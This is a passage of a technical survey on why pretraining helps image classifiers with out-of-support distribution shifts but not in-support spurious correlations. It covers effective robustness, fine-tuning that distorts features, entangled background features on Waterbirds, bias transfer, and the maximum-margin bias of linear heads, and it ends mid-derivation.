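Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining by effective robustness, so that a general rise in accuracy would not count. For many shifts, models trained from scratch follow a clear trend, in which accuracy on ordinary test data predicts accuracy on shifted data. Researchers fit a line to this trend and measure how far a pretrained model rises above it:

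$$\text{ER} = A_{\text{shift}} - \Phi\left(a\, \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ref}}) + b\right).$$

Here $A_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_{\text{shift}}$ are the pretrained model's accuracies on ordinary and shifted data, and $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. Rescaling the accuracies with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, makes the trend closer to a straight line.

Suppose that models trained from scratch with 80% accuracy on ordinary data typically reach 68% on shifted data. A pretrained model that reaches 80% on ordinary data and 70% on shifted data then has an effective robustness of two percentage points. A pretrained model with far higher accuracy on both has no effective robustness if it lies on the trend line for models trained from scratch. The measure makes sense only where that trend is strong, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts with a strong trend.

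### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then evaluated 55 models that other researchers had pretrained on different data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had been pretrained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches of the ImageNet classes, some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that closely resemble the originals, their highest effective robustness was 1.80%.

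These test sets differ in many ways besides support, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also built four shifts by editing or resampling ImageNet.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's tint, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | Half the classes are common and half rare, at 80 to 20 | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
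| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, were fine-tuned and compared with the same architecture trained from scratch. They had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support ones. How the head was initialized (with random weights, from a linear probe or, for CLIP, from the class names) made no difference on the in-support shifts.

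The pretrained models did have higher effective robustness to the spurious tint when the correlation was very strong, with a class-specific tint on 90% of the training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is "close" to an out-of-support one, because so few training images have a random tint, and that pretraining may help a model extrapolate from those few. Very gentle fine-tuning, with a low learning rate or few epochs, also preserved some of CLIP's robustness to the spurious tint, but it generally lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data.

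For natural shifts, they divided each test set into in-support and out-of-support pictures. They trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in the shifted test set, and used its output to estimate how likely each picture was under the two distributions. A picture counted as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted set.

On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, effective robustness was much higher on the out-of-support pictures than on the in-support ones. The out-of-support pictures are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained after Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support pictures. Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 ImageNet-R pictures were in-support. Accuracy on the in-support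 sketches therefore has a standard error of up to four percentage points.

Pretraining does not always help with out-of-support examples. On ImageNet-V2, it gave little effective robustness in either group, although the classifier had marked 8,080 of the 10,000 pictures as out-of-support. The likely reason is that these pictures look very similar to ImageNet's but are harder to classify, so extrapolation was never the main difficulty.

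Pretraining can make extrapolation worse, just as starting a weight at −2 can when the correct value is +2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues with a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. This model was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not.

### Combining pretraining with less biased data

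If pretraining and methods against bias correct different errors, using both should correct more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMoW, a satellite image dataset. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and some regions have far fewer images than others. A good model must therefore extrapolate to later years and perform well on regions with few images.

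They started from a pretrained CLIP model to help with differences between years, and used Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the head on balanced data, to help with differences between regions. Each method gave some effective robustness on the worst region, and the combination gave the most. Pretraining and the balanced head corrected errors on mostly different test images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

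The separation was less clear in a synthetic version built from CIFAR-10. In the training set, 80% of the images had a class-specific tint, while the test images had random tints and a black border. Combining pretraining with randomly tinted training images gave the highest accuracy on the shifted data, but not the highest effective robustness. The two methods also corrected more of the same images, perhaps because every test image required the model both to extrapolate and to ignore the tint.

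Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran one experiment with only 64 images of faces. They took 32 photographs of women from CelebA and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, blond or not blond. The model sometimes altered eyes or skin as well, so they kept only its changes to the hair. As a result, age, hairstyle and everything else that might accompany blond hair occurred equally often in both classes.

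A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, measured using worst-group accuracy as the accuracy under shift. The same model fine-tuned on CelebA's full training set of 162,770 images had very little effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy.

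The training set contained no men, yet the pretrained model applied what it learned about women's hair to men better than models trained from scratch did. This fits the theorem, because gender did not vary in the training data, so nothing in training pushed the model to give it weight, and the model's behaviour on men depended on pretraining. The figure of 64 understates the data involved, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets from a pool of 16,000 images.

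### Fine-tuning can damage good features

Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied fully fine-tuned models, and they note that models with a frozen extractor are often more robust. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) had offered an explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a linear network $f(x) = v^{\top} B x$ with extractor $B$ and head $v$. Fine-tuning changes how $B$ maps directions in which the training inputs vary, but not directions orthogonal to them. The head adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly.

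For example, suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained extractor computes this sum as its only feature. The head is a single number $v$, starting at zero, and the only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 1. A linear probe learns $v = 1$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and the extractor's weight on $x_1$ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, $v$ ends at about 0.79 and the weight at about 1.27. The extractor's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. It fits the training example exactly, but its answers are off by 21% for inputs along the $x_2$ axis.

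Kumar and colleagues prove that with perfect pretrained features and under mild conditions, a linear probe makes no error on shifted data, while a network fine-tuned from a random head makes some error at every point in training. To address this, they train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, the head would start at 1, so no parameters would need to change.

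They compared the methods on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from North American satellite images to African and European ones.

| Method | Average ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen by accuracy on the shifted data, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe. In one dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of ordinary images will move more, as they did here, though the difference is modest. Starting fine-tuning from a linear probe reduced both distances to about 0.001.

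The linear probe did worse than fine-tuning on the two test sets that closely resemble the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, which imitates CIFAR-10, the linear probe scored 82.7% and fine-tuning scored 92.3%. The linear probe also did worse on the animal images when the pretrained features were poorer, scoring 66% against 71% for fine-tuning.

The theory assumes that test inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, so it explains why freezing the pretrained features can preserve the ability to extrapolate. It gives no reason to expect freezing to help against an in-support bias. Consistent with this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no benefit from starting with a linear probe on the in-support shifts they tested.

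### What features must be like for a shift to be harmless

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) asked in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* which features from an extractor guarantee that any head with the lowest possible training loss also does as well as possible on the test data. They call each source of data, such as photographs or sketches, a domain, and assume that the best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain.

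Their theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. The features must retain enough information to predict the label as well as the original input does, across all domains. Their support must also be the same in every domain, meaning that every feature vector that can occur in one domain can occur in the others:

$$\text{supp}\, p(z \mid d) = \text{supp}\, p(z) \quad \text{for every domain } d .$$

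If sketches produced feature vectors that no photograph produces, a head trained on photographs could assign them any label without increasing its training loss. But if sketches and photographs of dogs produce the same vectors, the head will give them the same label.

An extractor generally cannot meet these conditions by luck. Ruan and colleagues prove that without knowledge of the test domains, no method of learning features reliably produces a better extractor than one that outputs the same vector for every input. Pretraining can supply this knowledge if its data cover the test domains. Ruan and colleagues argue that captions are especially suitable for this pretraining, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions.

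They tested frozen CLIP extractors with a linear head on DomainBed, a benchmark that leaves one domain out of training and tests on it. The baseline was a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 66.4% | 41.3% | 53.0% |
| Frozen CLIP ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 70.6% | 47.7% | 29.6% |
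| Frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 | 93.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% | 36.9% |

CLIP did better on collections of photographs, drawings and paintings, and much worse on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's pretraining data, which probably include few such pictures. But when they trained a small network on the frozen ViT-B/32 with data from every domain, including the test domain, accuracy on TerraIncognita rose to 76.5%. So the features already contained much of the necessary information, but a linear head trained on the other domains had not used it.

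The theorem assumes unlimited training data and a head that can compute any function. Under these assumptions, a head with the lowest possible loss makes the best prediction for every kind of input that occurs in training, however rare, so an in-support shift does no harm. The difficulty of Waterbirds must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as having only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land.

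### Coloured squares and waterbirds

Results on Lesort's Spurious CIFAR2 fit the rule. At full correlation, the clean test images are out-of-support, and pretraining almost removed the harm from the spurious correlation. At 75% correlation, the clean test images are in-support, and the network could learn from clean training images even without pretraining.

However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem does not explain Lesort's result. It concerns the starting weights of a model with a fixed input space, whereas Lesort changed the head's inputs by encoding the pictures with a pretrained model. If he is right that the CIFAR-100 features do not respond to the square, a frog with a square and a frog without one have nearly the same feature vector. A shift that is out-of-support in pixels would then be in-support in the features, as Ruan and colleagues require.

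Waterbirds is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its training set includes some mismatched pictures, so the shift is in-support, yet better extractors raised worst-group accuracy by up to 45 points. Part of this gain must come from higher ordinary accuracy. The Waterbirds studies described earlier did not fit a line to models trained from scratch, so we cannot calculate effective robustness from their results.

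Average and worst-group accuracy can move closely together once a method has dealt with the background. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, both rose by 3.4 points as the CLIP extractors got larger, average accuracy from 93.4% to 96.8% and worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.0%. But ordinary accuracy cannot explain all the results in the earlier studies, as Ghosal and colleagues' background-swap test showed. Freezing the extractor does not explain the gains either, since Ghosal and colleagues got theirs with full fine-tuning.

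A more plausible explanation is that Waterbirds is close to being out-of-support. Its correlation of 95% is stronger than the 90% at which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found an exception to their rule. They interpret Tu and colleagues' language results in the same way, arguing that pretraining helps a model extrapolate from a handful of counterexamples but doesn't remove the bias itself. On this view, support is a matter of degree. The 2025 theory paper by Liu and colleagues lists the share of counterexamples in four datasets: 5% in Waterbirds and in a set of cats and dogs with skewed backgrounds, 0.5% in the face dataset BFFHQ, and none in ImageNet-9. Only ImageNet-9 is strictly out-of-support, but BFFHQ is close.

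The number of counterexamples may matter more than their share of the training set. Pretraining gave very little effective robustness on CelebA, even though blond men make up less than 1% of its training set. Judged by share, CelebA would be closer to out-of-support than Waterbirds, but it has 1,387 blond men, compared with 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

A better extractor can also help when the starting weights do not matter, because it changes the inputs of the head. Suppose an extractor outputs two numbers, each +1 or −1, for the apparent type of bird and for the background. The background agrees with the label in 95% of training pictures. If the classes are equally common and the two numbers err independently, logistic regression gives each number the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the number agrees with the label. The background therefore gets a weight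 of $\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$.

With an extractor that recognises the bird correctly 90% of the time, the classifier gives the bird a weight of 2.20. The background outweighs the bird whenever the two disagree, so the classifier gets every mismatched picture wrong. With an extractor that is right 99% of the time, the bird's weight is 4.60 and it outweighs the background, so accuracy on mismatched pictures rises from 0% to 99%. Ordinary accuracy rises only from 95% to 99%. The training procedure and the bias in the data are the same in both cases, and in each case the final weights don't depend on the starting weights.

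The rule therefore holds best for the comparison Cohen-Wang and colleagues made, between fine-tuned and from-scratch models with the same ordinary accuracy. It does not imply that all extractors are equally vulnerable to an in-support bias.

### Evidence since 2025

Several later papers bear on the rule, although they ask somewhat different questions. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared training from scratch with ImageNet pretraining across many methods and shifts. For one method, pretraining raised accuracy from 57.6% to 80.8% on artificial datasets and from 48.9% to 65.9% on real ones. Spurious correlations, with 1% counterexamples in the training data, were still much harder than the other shifts, even when those were combined.

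*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much classifiers rely on where things appear in a picture. Consistent with the rule, fine-tuned models were much more accurate than models trained from scratch but relied on position only slightly less. The ImageNet model they started from already had some position bias.

Results on tabular data are similar. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on many tables under shifts in credit, childhood lead exposure and voting data. Models pretrained on real tables tended to perform best on the shifted data, but their drop in performance from ordinary to shifted data was no smaller than that of other models. This drop is a cruder measure than effective robustness, which accounts for the drop expected of a model with the same accuracy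 on ordinary data.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) again found that GroupDRO fails on Waterbirds when the training set has no counterexamples. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 82.2% when it was trained on the full set.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used a version of Waterbirds with a second misleading cue besides the background. Across six pretrained models, from a ResNet-18 to a large CLIP transformer, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training rose from 54.7% to 85.4%, but none of the models stopped relying on the cues. The paper also tested CLIP without any training on Waterbirds, using a head built from written descriptions of the classes. With the same image features, the larger CLIP model's worst-group accuracy was 83.5% when the descriptions were based on species and 34.5% when they mentioned habitat.

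## The spurious information that frozen features still carry

In the last of these experiments, the same CLIP image features gave very different results depending on whether the head's descriptions concerned species or habitat. The features therefore contained information about both. This is normal for a general-purpose extractor, because the people who train it do not know what tasks it will be used for. Someone sorting photographs by landscape needs the background and would find the bird a distraction. Other tasks depend on textures or gender.

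Zaazou and Thomas, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried to measure how strongly extractors represent backgrounds. They pasted random objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures. They then compared each picture's feature vector, $v_{ab}$, with the vectors for the object alone, $v_a$, and the background alone, $v_b$:

$$S = \frac{v_{ab} \cdot (v_a + v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab} \rVert \, \lVert v_a + v_b \rVert} .$$

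A score of 1 means that the picture's vector points in the same direction as the sum of its parts' vectors. Among the vision transformers, SigLIP 2, a newer model trained on captioned images, scored 0.91, CLIP scored 0.82, and the self-supervised DINOv2 scored 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the background remains strongly encoded in SigLIP 2 and CLIP.

The score needs a baseline, however, because it would be high even if an extractor ignored the background completely. In that case $v_{ab}$ would equal $v_a$, and the score would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for unit vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$ at right angles, or 0.87 for unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. In a more convincing test, Zaazou and Thomas pasted one object onto many backgrounds and averaged the resulting CLIP-type vectors. As they added backgrounds, the average matched the name of the object better and the names of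 background types worse, so the individual vectors must have contained background information.

### Entangled features on Waterbirds

If some coordinates of the feature vector represented the bird and others the background, one could delete the background coordinates. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* with three frozen extractors: a ResNet-50, a RegNetY and a DINOv2 transformer. They used a segmentation model to locate the bird in each training picture. They then scored each coordinate by estimating how much each pixel influenced its value and subtracting the average influence of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels. Finally, they trained a linear head on the highest-scoring coordinates.

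Keeping only the best 100 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The same procedure helped with RegNetY but made results worse with DINOv2, whose coordinates differed less in their scores. Selection no longer helped the ResNet-50 after a random rotation of its features, which shows that some of its coordinates specialised in the bird or the background. Even when the bird's exact location was known, deleting coordinates removed only part of the problem.

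Darbinyan and colleagues' hypothesis is that the features entangle core and spurious information linearly. As a toy example, let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let $g$ be +1 for water and −1 for land, and suppose the extractor outputs

$$u = b + g, \qquad v = b - g .$$

Each coordinate depends on both the bird and the background. Deleting $v$ leaves only $u$, which is 0 for every mismatched picture, whichever bird it shows. But $u + v = 2b$, so the output of a head that weights the two coordinates equally depends only on the bird.

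To find such combinations in real features, they trained a linear autoencoder. One linear map turns the feature vector $z$ into a new vector with three parts, and another reconstructs $z$ from it. The part $z_y$ must predict the label, $z_c$ must predict the background, and $z_n$ holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. Training minimises

$$L = \text{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + \text{CE}(\hat{c}, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y, z_c) .$$

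The first two terms penalise wrong predictions of the label $y$ and the background $c$, and the third penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{z}$. The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, penalises statistical dependence between $z_y$ and $z_c$. In the original training set the bird and background are dependent, so Darbinyan and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally common. The method therefore needs group labels.

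For the ResNet-50, linear heads trained on different versions of the features gave these results:

| Features | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All original coordinates | 60.2% |
| 20 principal components of the original features | 51.3% |
| 100 coordinates that respond most to the bird | 67.7% |
| Label part, $z_y$ | 78.7% |
| 20 principal components of $z_y$ | 81.7% |
| All original coordinates, with the head trained on test pictures | 82.9% |

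The last row is an estimate of the best result a linear head could reach. To get this estimate, Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear head on part of the test set, where background does not predict the label, and tested it on the rest. The estimate has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so it is indistinguishable from the 81.7% in the row above.

Principal components are the directions in which the features vary most. In the original features, these usually include the background, and linear heads tend to favour high-variance directions. The encoder had apparently reduced the variance along the background directions in $z_y$, so the same step applied to $z_y$ removed background information and kept information about the bird.

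A linear map followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear head on the original features. A head with 81.7% worst-group accuracy therefore existed from the start, but ordinary training did not find it. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the head is trained. Darbinyan and colleagues ran their optimiser without regularisation, and note that stochastic gradient descent with early stopping can find better heads. This may be why Mehta and colleagues had obtained 69.7% from a frozen ResNet-50.

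### CLIP features grouped by background

You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, looked for the same problem in CLIP. They plotted its Waterbirds features with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that draw long vectors as points on a plane and try to keep close neighbours together. The points grouped by background rather than by type of bird, even after ordinary training on Waterbirds. Heat maps of CLIP's ResNet-50 also showed the last layer often concentrating on a small area of background.

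Such plots show which differences contribute most to the distances between pictures. A linear head may still be able to use a feature that contributes little to those distances, and judging by You and colleagues' accuracy figures, the type of bird was probably one such feature. With CLIP's vision transformer, worst-group accuracy was 57.9% after ordinary training and 89.7% after retraining the last layer with group labels. On CelebA, the same change raised it from 23.3% to 85.6%.

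### Associations acquired in pretraining

In these examples the extractor encodes the background, and the downstream training data link it to the label. Pretraining can also create this link. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports that on Waterbirds, CLIP's features for background patches match a generic description such as "a photo of a bird" better than its features for the bird do. The pattern does not appear on CelebA, where the spurious cue is in the face. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP tends to predict trains when it sees railway tracks. Both papers attribute these results to things that often occur together in the pretraining data.

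In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) controlled the pretraining data, so they could test the cause directly. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, left the labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18. They then froze it and trained new heads on other datasets, none of which contained the square. To measure the bias, they added the square to test pictures that the model had classified correctly and measured the share it then got wrong. On every target dataset they tried, this share was higher than for a model pretrained on unaltered ImageNet. It did not clearly depend on how many dog pictures had carried the square.

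Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Salman and colleagues then added squares to the target training data at random, equally often in every class. This removed the bias when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only partly removed it when they froze the extractor.

Entanglement would explain the difference. If a coordinate represented only the square, using it would not improve the head's predictions on the balanced data. But if the only coordinate that responds to fur also responds to the square, any weight that makes the head's output depend on the fur also makes it depend on the square. Full fine-tuning can change the coordinate itself.

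The same thing happened with gender, a natural cue. Salman and colleagues pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 CelebA pictures, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They froze it and trained a new head on equal numbers of old and young women. The classifier was still more likely to call men old. Adding men to the new training data, again with equal numbers of old and young, did not remove the bias.

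In two further experiments, the new training data did not contain the cue. A model pretrained on pictures in which dogs appeared with people, and cats did not, remained sensitive to people after training on cats and dogs without people. An ordinary ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10 reacted to a chain-link pattern, which is typical of one ImageNet class, just as it did to tennis balls. In both cases, the bias also survived full fine-tuning. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem that training cannot correct weights in directions in which the training data do not vary.

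Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They also found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but relatively small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with little loss of performance. Both groups agree that the composition of the new data matters. Salman and colleagues also found that balanced data may not be enough when the extractor is frozen.

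### Reading spurious concepts from a head's weights

Someone who adapts a pretrained model may not know which cues to test for. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* presents BEE, a method for searching for them in the weights of the trained head. BEE uses a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same vector space. Each class's weight vector in the head starts as the embedding $M(\cdot)$ of the class name, and training on the new dataset moves it.

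BEE takes a list of candidate concepts from automatically written captions of the training pictures and removes those related to any of the classes. For each remaining concept $c$ and class $k$, it computes

$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot M(c) .$$

A high score means that the concept raises the score of class $k$ much more than that of some other class. On Waterbirds, the method found "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. The method needs no counterexamples because it does not use the model's mistakes.

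On ImageNet, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". To test this, its developers used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen but no fire truck, and checked the pictures by hand. All the classifiers in this table recognised every peafowl when it appeared without firemen:

| Classifier | Accuracy on peafowl with firemen |
|---|---|
| Linear head on CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.3% |
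| AlexNet | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3% |
| RegNetY 16GF, pretrained on SWAG | 99.6% |

The paper's headline claim, that such concepts cut accuracy on the tested ImageNet classes "by up to 95%", comes from this experiment. The figure is a drop of about 95 percentage points for one class, with one added concept, in generated pictures. Only AlexNet, a network from the early 2010s, and the linear head on CLIP lost this much accuracy, while the accuracy of several newer classifiers hardly changed. In a smaller test with 40 pictures from another generator, the CLIP head's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%.

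The paper also reports that the cues persist under full fine-tuning and transfer across models. It bases this on the fact that they mislead networks trained in full on ImageNet, many of which have no connection with CLIP. Each model could have learned the bias on its own, because all of them trained on pictures in which firefighters often appear with fire engines. The paper concludes that these cues come more from the downstream dataset than from the pretrained model. But the score cannot separate the two sources, because it uses the final weights, which still include the "fire truck" embedding that training started from.

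### A formal definition of disentanglement

The 2025 theory paper by Liu and colleagues defines precisely what it means for one extractor to separate core and group features better than another. In the formula given earlier, an extractor outputs $p$ copies of the core features $z$, one clean and the rest mixed with the group features $\xi$. A strong extractor "partially disentangles" the two kinds of feature because its $p$ is no larger than a weak extractor's. Complete disentanglement would mean $p = 1$, with $z$ as the only output, but the paper assumes this of neither extractor.

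The label is $z \cdot \beta$ plus noise, for some fixed weights $\beta$. A head that puts the weights $\beta$ on the clean copy of $z$ and zero on everything else is therefore correct for every group, even with the weak extractor. How close training gets to those weights depends on the number of examples. For a head trained on $n$ labelled examples, in the limit of many examples and many core features, Liu and colleagues derive an excess error of

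$$\sigma_y^2\, \frac{d_z}{n} \left( p + \frac{(\eta_{\text{test}} - \eta_{\text{train}})^2\, \lVert \mu_\varphi \rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2} \right).$$

Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $d_z$ is the number of core features, and $\eta$ is the minority group's share of the data. The vector $\mu_\varphi$ is the difference between the groups in the extractor's representation, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the variance of the group features within each group. The first term in the bracket is larger for a weak extractor. The second comes from the spurious correlation and disappears if the minority share is the same in training and test. Both shrink as $n$ grows, because label noise then causes the classifier to put smaller mistaken weights on the mixed copies of $z$.

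The paper does not test whether real extractors have this form. A linear head can always recover $z$ even from the weak extractor's features, so they are less entangled than those of a frozen network whose only coordinate for fur also responds to a yellow square.

### What a head can do with both kinds of information

A linear head can ignore the background if some combination of the features responds to the bird alone, but training must favour that combination. Counterexamples and group labels can make it do so, and a written description of the cue can help to some extent. In an experiment with BEE, all counterexamples were removed from the training data, and a penalty pushed the head to treat each spurious concept alike for every class. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost 15 points on Waterbirds, to 57.9%, but by less than one point on CelebA.

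No choice of weights can make up for features that represent the bird poorly. Darbinyan and colleagues' ResNet-50 heads reached only about 83% even when trained on pictures in which the background was uninformative. Improving on that requires a different extractor or a change to the existing one.

Changing the extractor can also remove useful information, as an experiment in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* shows. BAP trains the extractor to make its features independent of the background. The training target for each object is its average vector over many backgrounds. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced these targets with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic pictures like those used in training, but as low as 11.7% on real-world pictures. The extractor had learned to ignore the backgrounds but had lost much of the other information in its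 features.

A frozen extractor still encodes the background in the feature vector, no matter how well the head has learned to ignore it. If the head later trains on data in which the background again predicts the label, the head can go back to using the background.

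## How a linear classifier chooses among frozen features

Darbinyan and colleagues studied frozen ResNet-50 features on which a linear head could reach 81.7% worst-group accuracy, but ordinary training found one that reached 60.2%. Many heads can fit the training data. Because the head is a logistic regression, the problem is simple enough that we can work out which of them gradient descent approaches.

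### The maximum-margin solution

Let $x$ be the feature vector from the frozen extractor, $y$ the label (+1 or −1) and $w$ the head's weights. The margin of an example is $y\, w \cdot x$, which is positive when the head classifies the example correctly. The training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. This is common when the feature vector is long and the examples are few.

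On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum. Doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit as training continues. The predicted class depends only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution,

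$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i .$$

These are the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. An example's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by $\lVert w \rVert$, so the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

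The proof depends on the shape of the loss. For large margins $m$, an example's loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and so is its pull on the weights. An example with a margin of 5 therefore pulls about 150 times as strongly as one with a margin of 10. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins (the support vectors) have much influence, and the weights become a weighted sum of them.

After $t$ steps the weights are $\hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$, where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting weights affect only the remainder, so their influence on the direction fades, but slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

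Most heads stop training long before the limit or include a penalty on large weights. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that the solution with an L2 penalty (a penalty on $\lVert w \rVert^2$) approaches the same direction as the penalty shrinks towards zero. A fixed penalty generally gives a different solution, as do optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

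### A worked example with two features

Suppose the extractor outputs two numbers. The core feature equals $y$, and the spurious feature equals $5a$, where $a$ is +1 or −1 and matches $y$ throughout training. The training inputs are then (1, 5) for one class and (−1, −5) for the other, and every example imposes the same condition, $w_1 + 5w_2 \ge 1$. The smallest weights that meet it are

$$\hat{w} = \left(\tfrac{1}{26},\, \tfrac{5}{26}\right) \approx (0.04,\, 0.19).$$

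A conflicting example with $y = 1$ has features (1, −5) and scores $\frac{1}{26} - \frac{25}{26} \approx -0.92$, so the head misclassifies it. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, would also classify all the training data with margin 1, but their squared length is 1, compared with 1/26 for the head's weights.

The two features predict the label equally well in training, so only their scale explains the difference. If the spurious feature has size $\gamma$, it gets $\gamma$ times the weight of the core feature and contributes $\gamma^2$ times as much to the score. At $\gamma = 5$ it contributes 96% of the score on a training example. At $\gamma = 1$ the two features would contribute equally, and an example where they conflict would score zero.

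Real extractors rarely encode the bird in one coordinate and the background in another, but rotating the features makes no difference here because the maximum-margin solution rotates with them. The classifier's choice depends on how much the features vary along the spurious direction, even if that direction is spread over many coordinates. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a related formula in which worst-group error depends on how closely the head's weights align with the core and spurious directions, and on how far apart the groups lie along each.

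If the training data also contains a single counterexample, (1, −5) with $y = 1$, the weights must also satisfy $w_1 - 5w_2 \ge 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are (1, 0), and the head gives the spurious feature zero weight. One counterexample is enough however many ordinary examples there are, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples occur, not on how often they occur.

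### Memorising the counterexamples

Linear heads trained in the ordinary way still rely on the background in Waterbirds, even though 240 training images show a bird on a background that doesn't match its type. This is partly because a real feature vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and some of them reflect peculiarities of a single picture. A head can use those entries to fit the mismatched images individually while still relying on the background for the rest.

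To see the effect, give the counterexample a private noise coordinate of size 20, which is zero for all other examples. Its features are now (1, −5, 20), and the maximum-margin solution is

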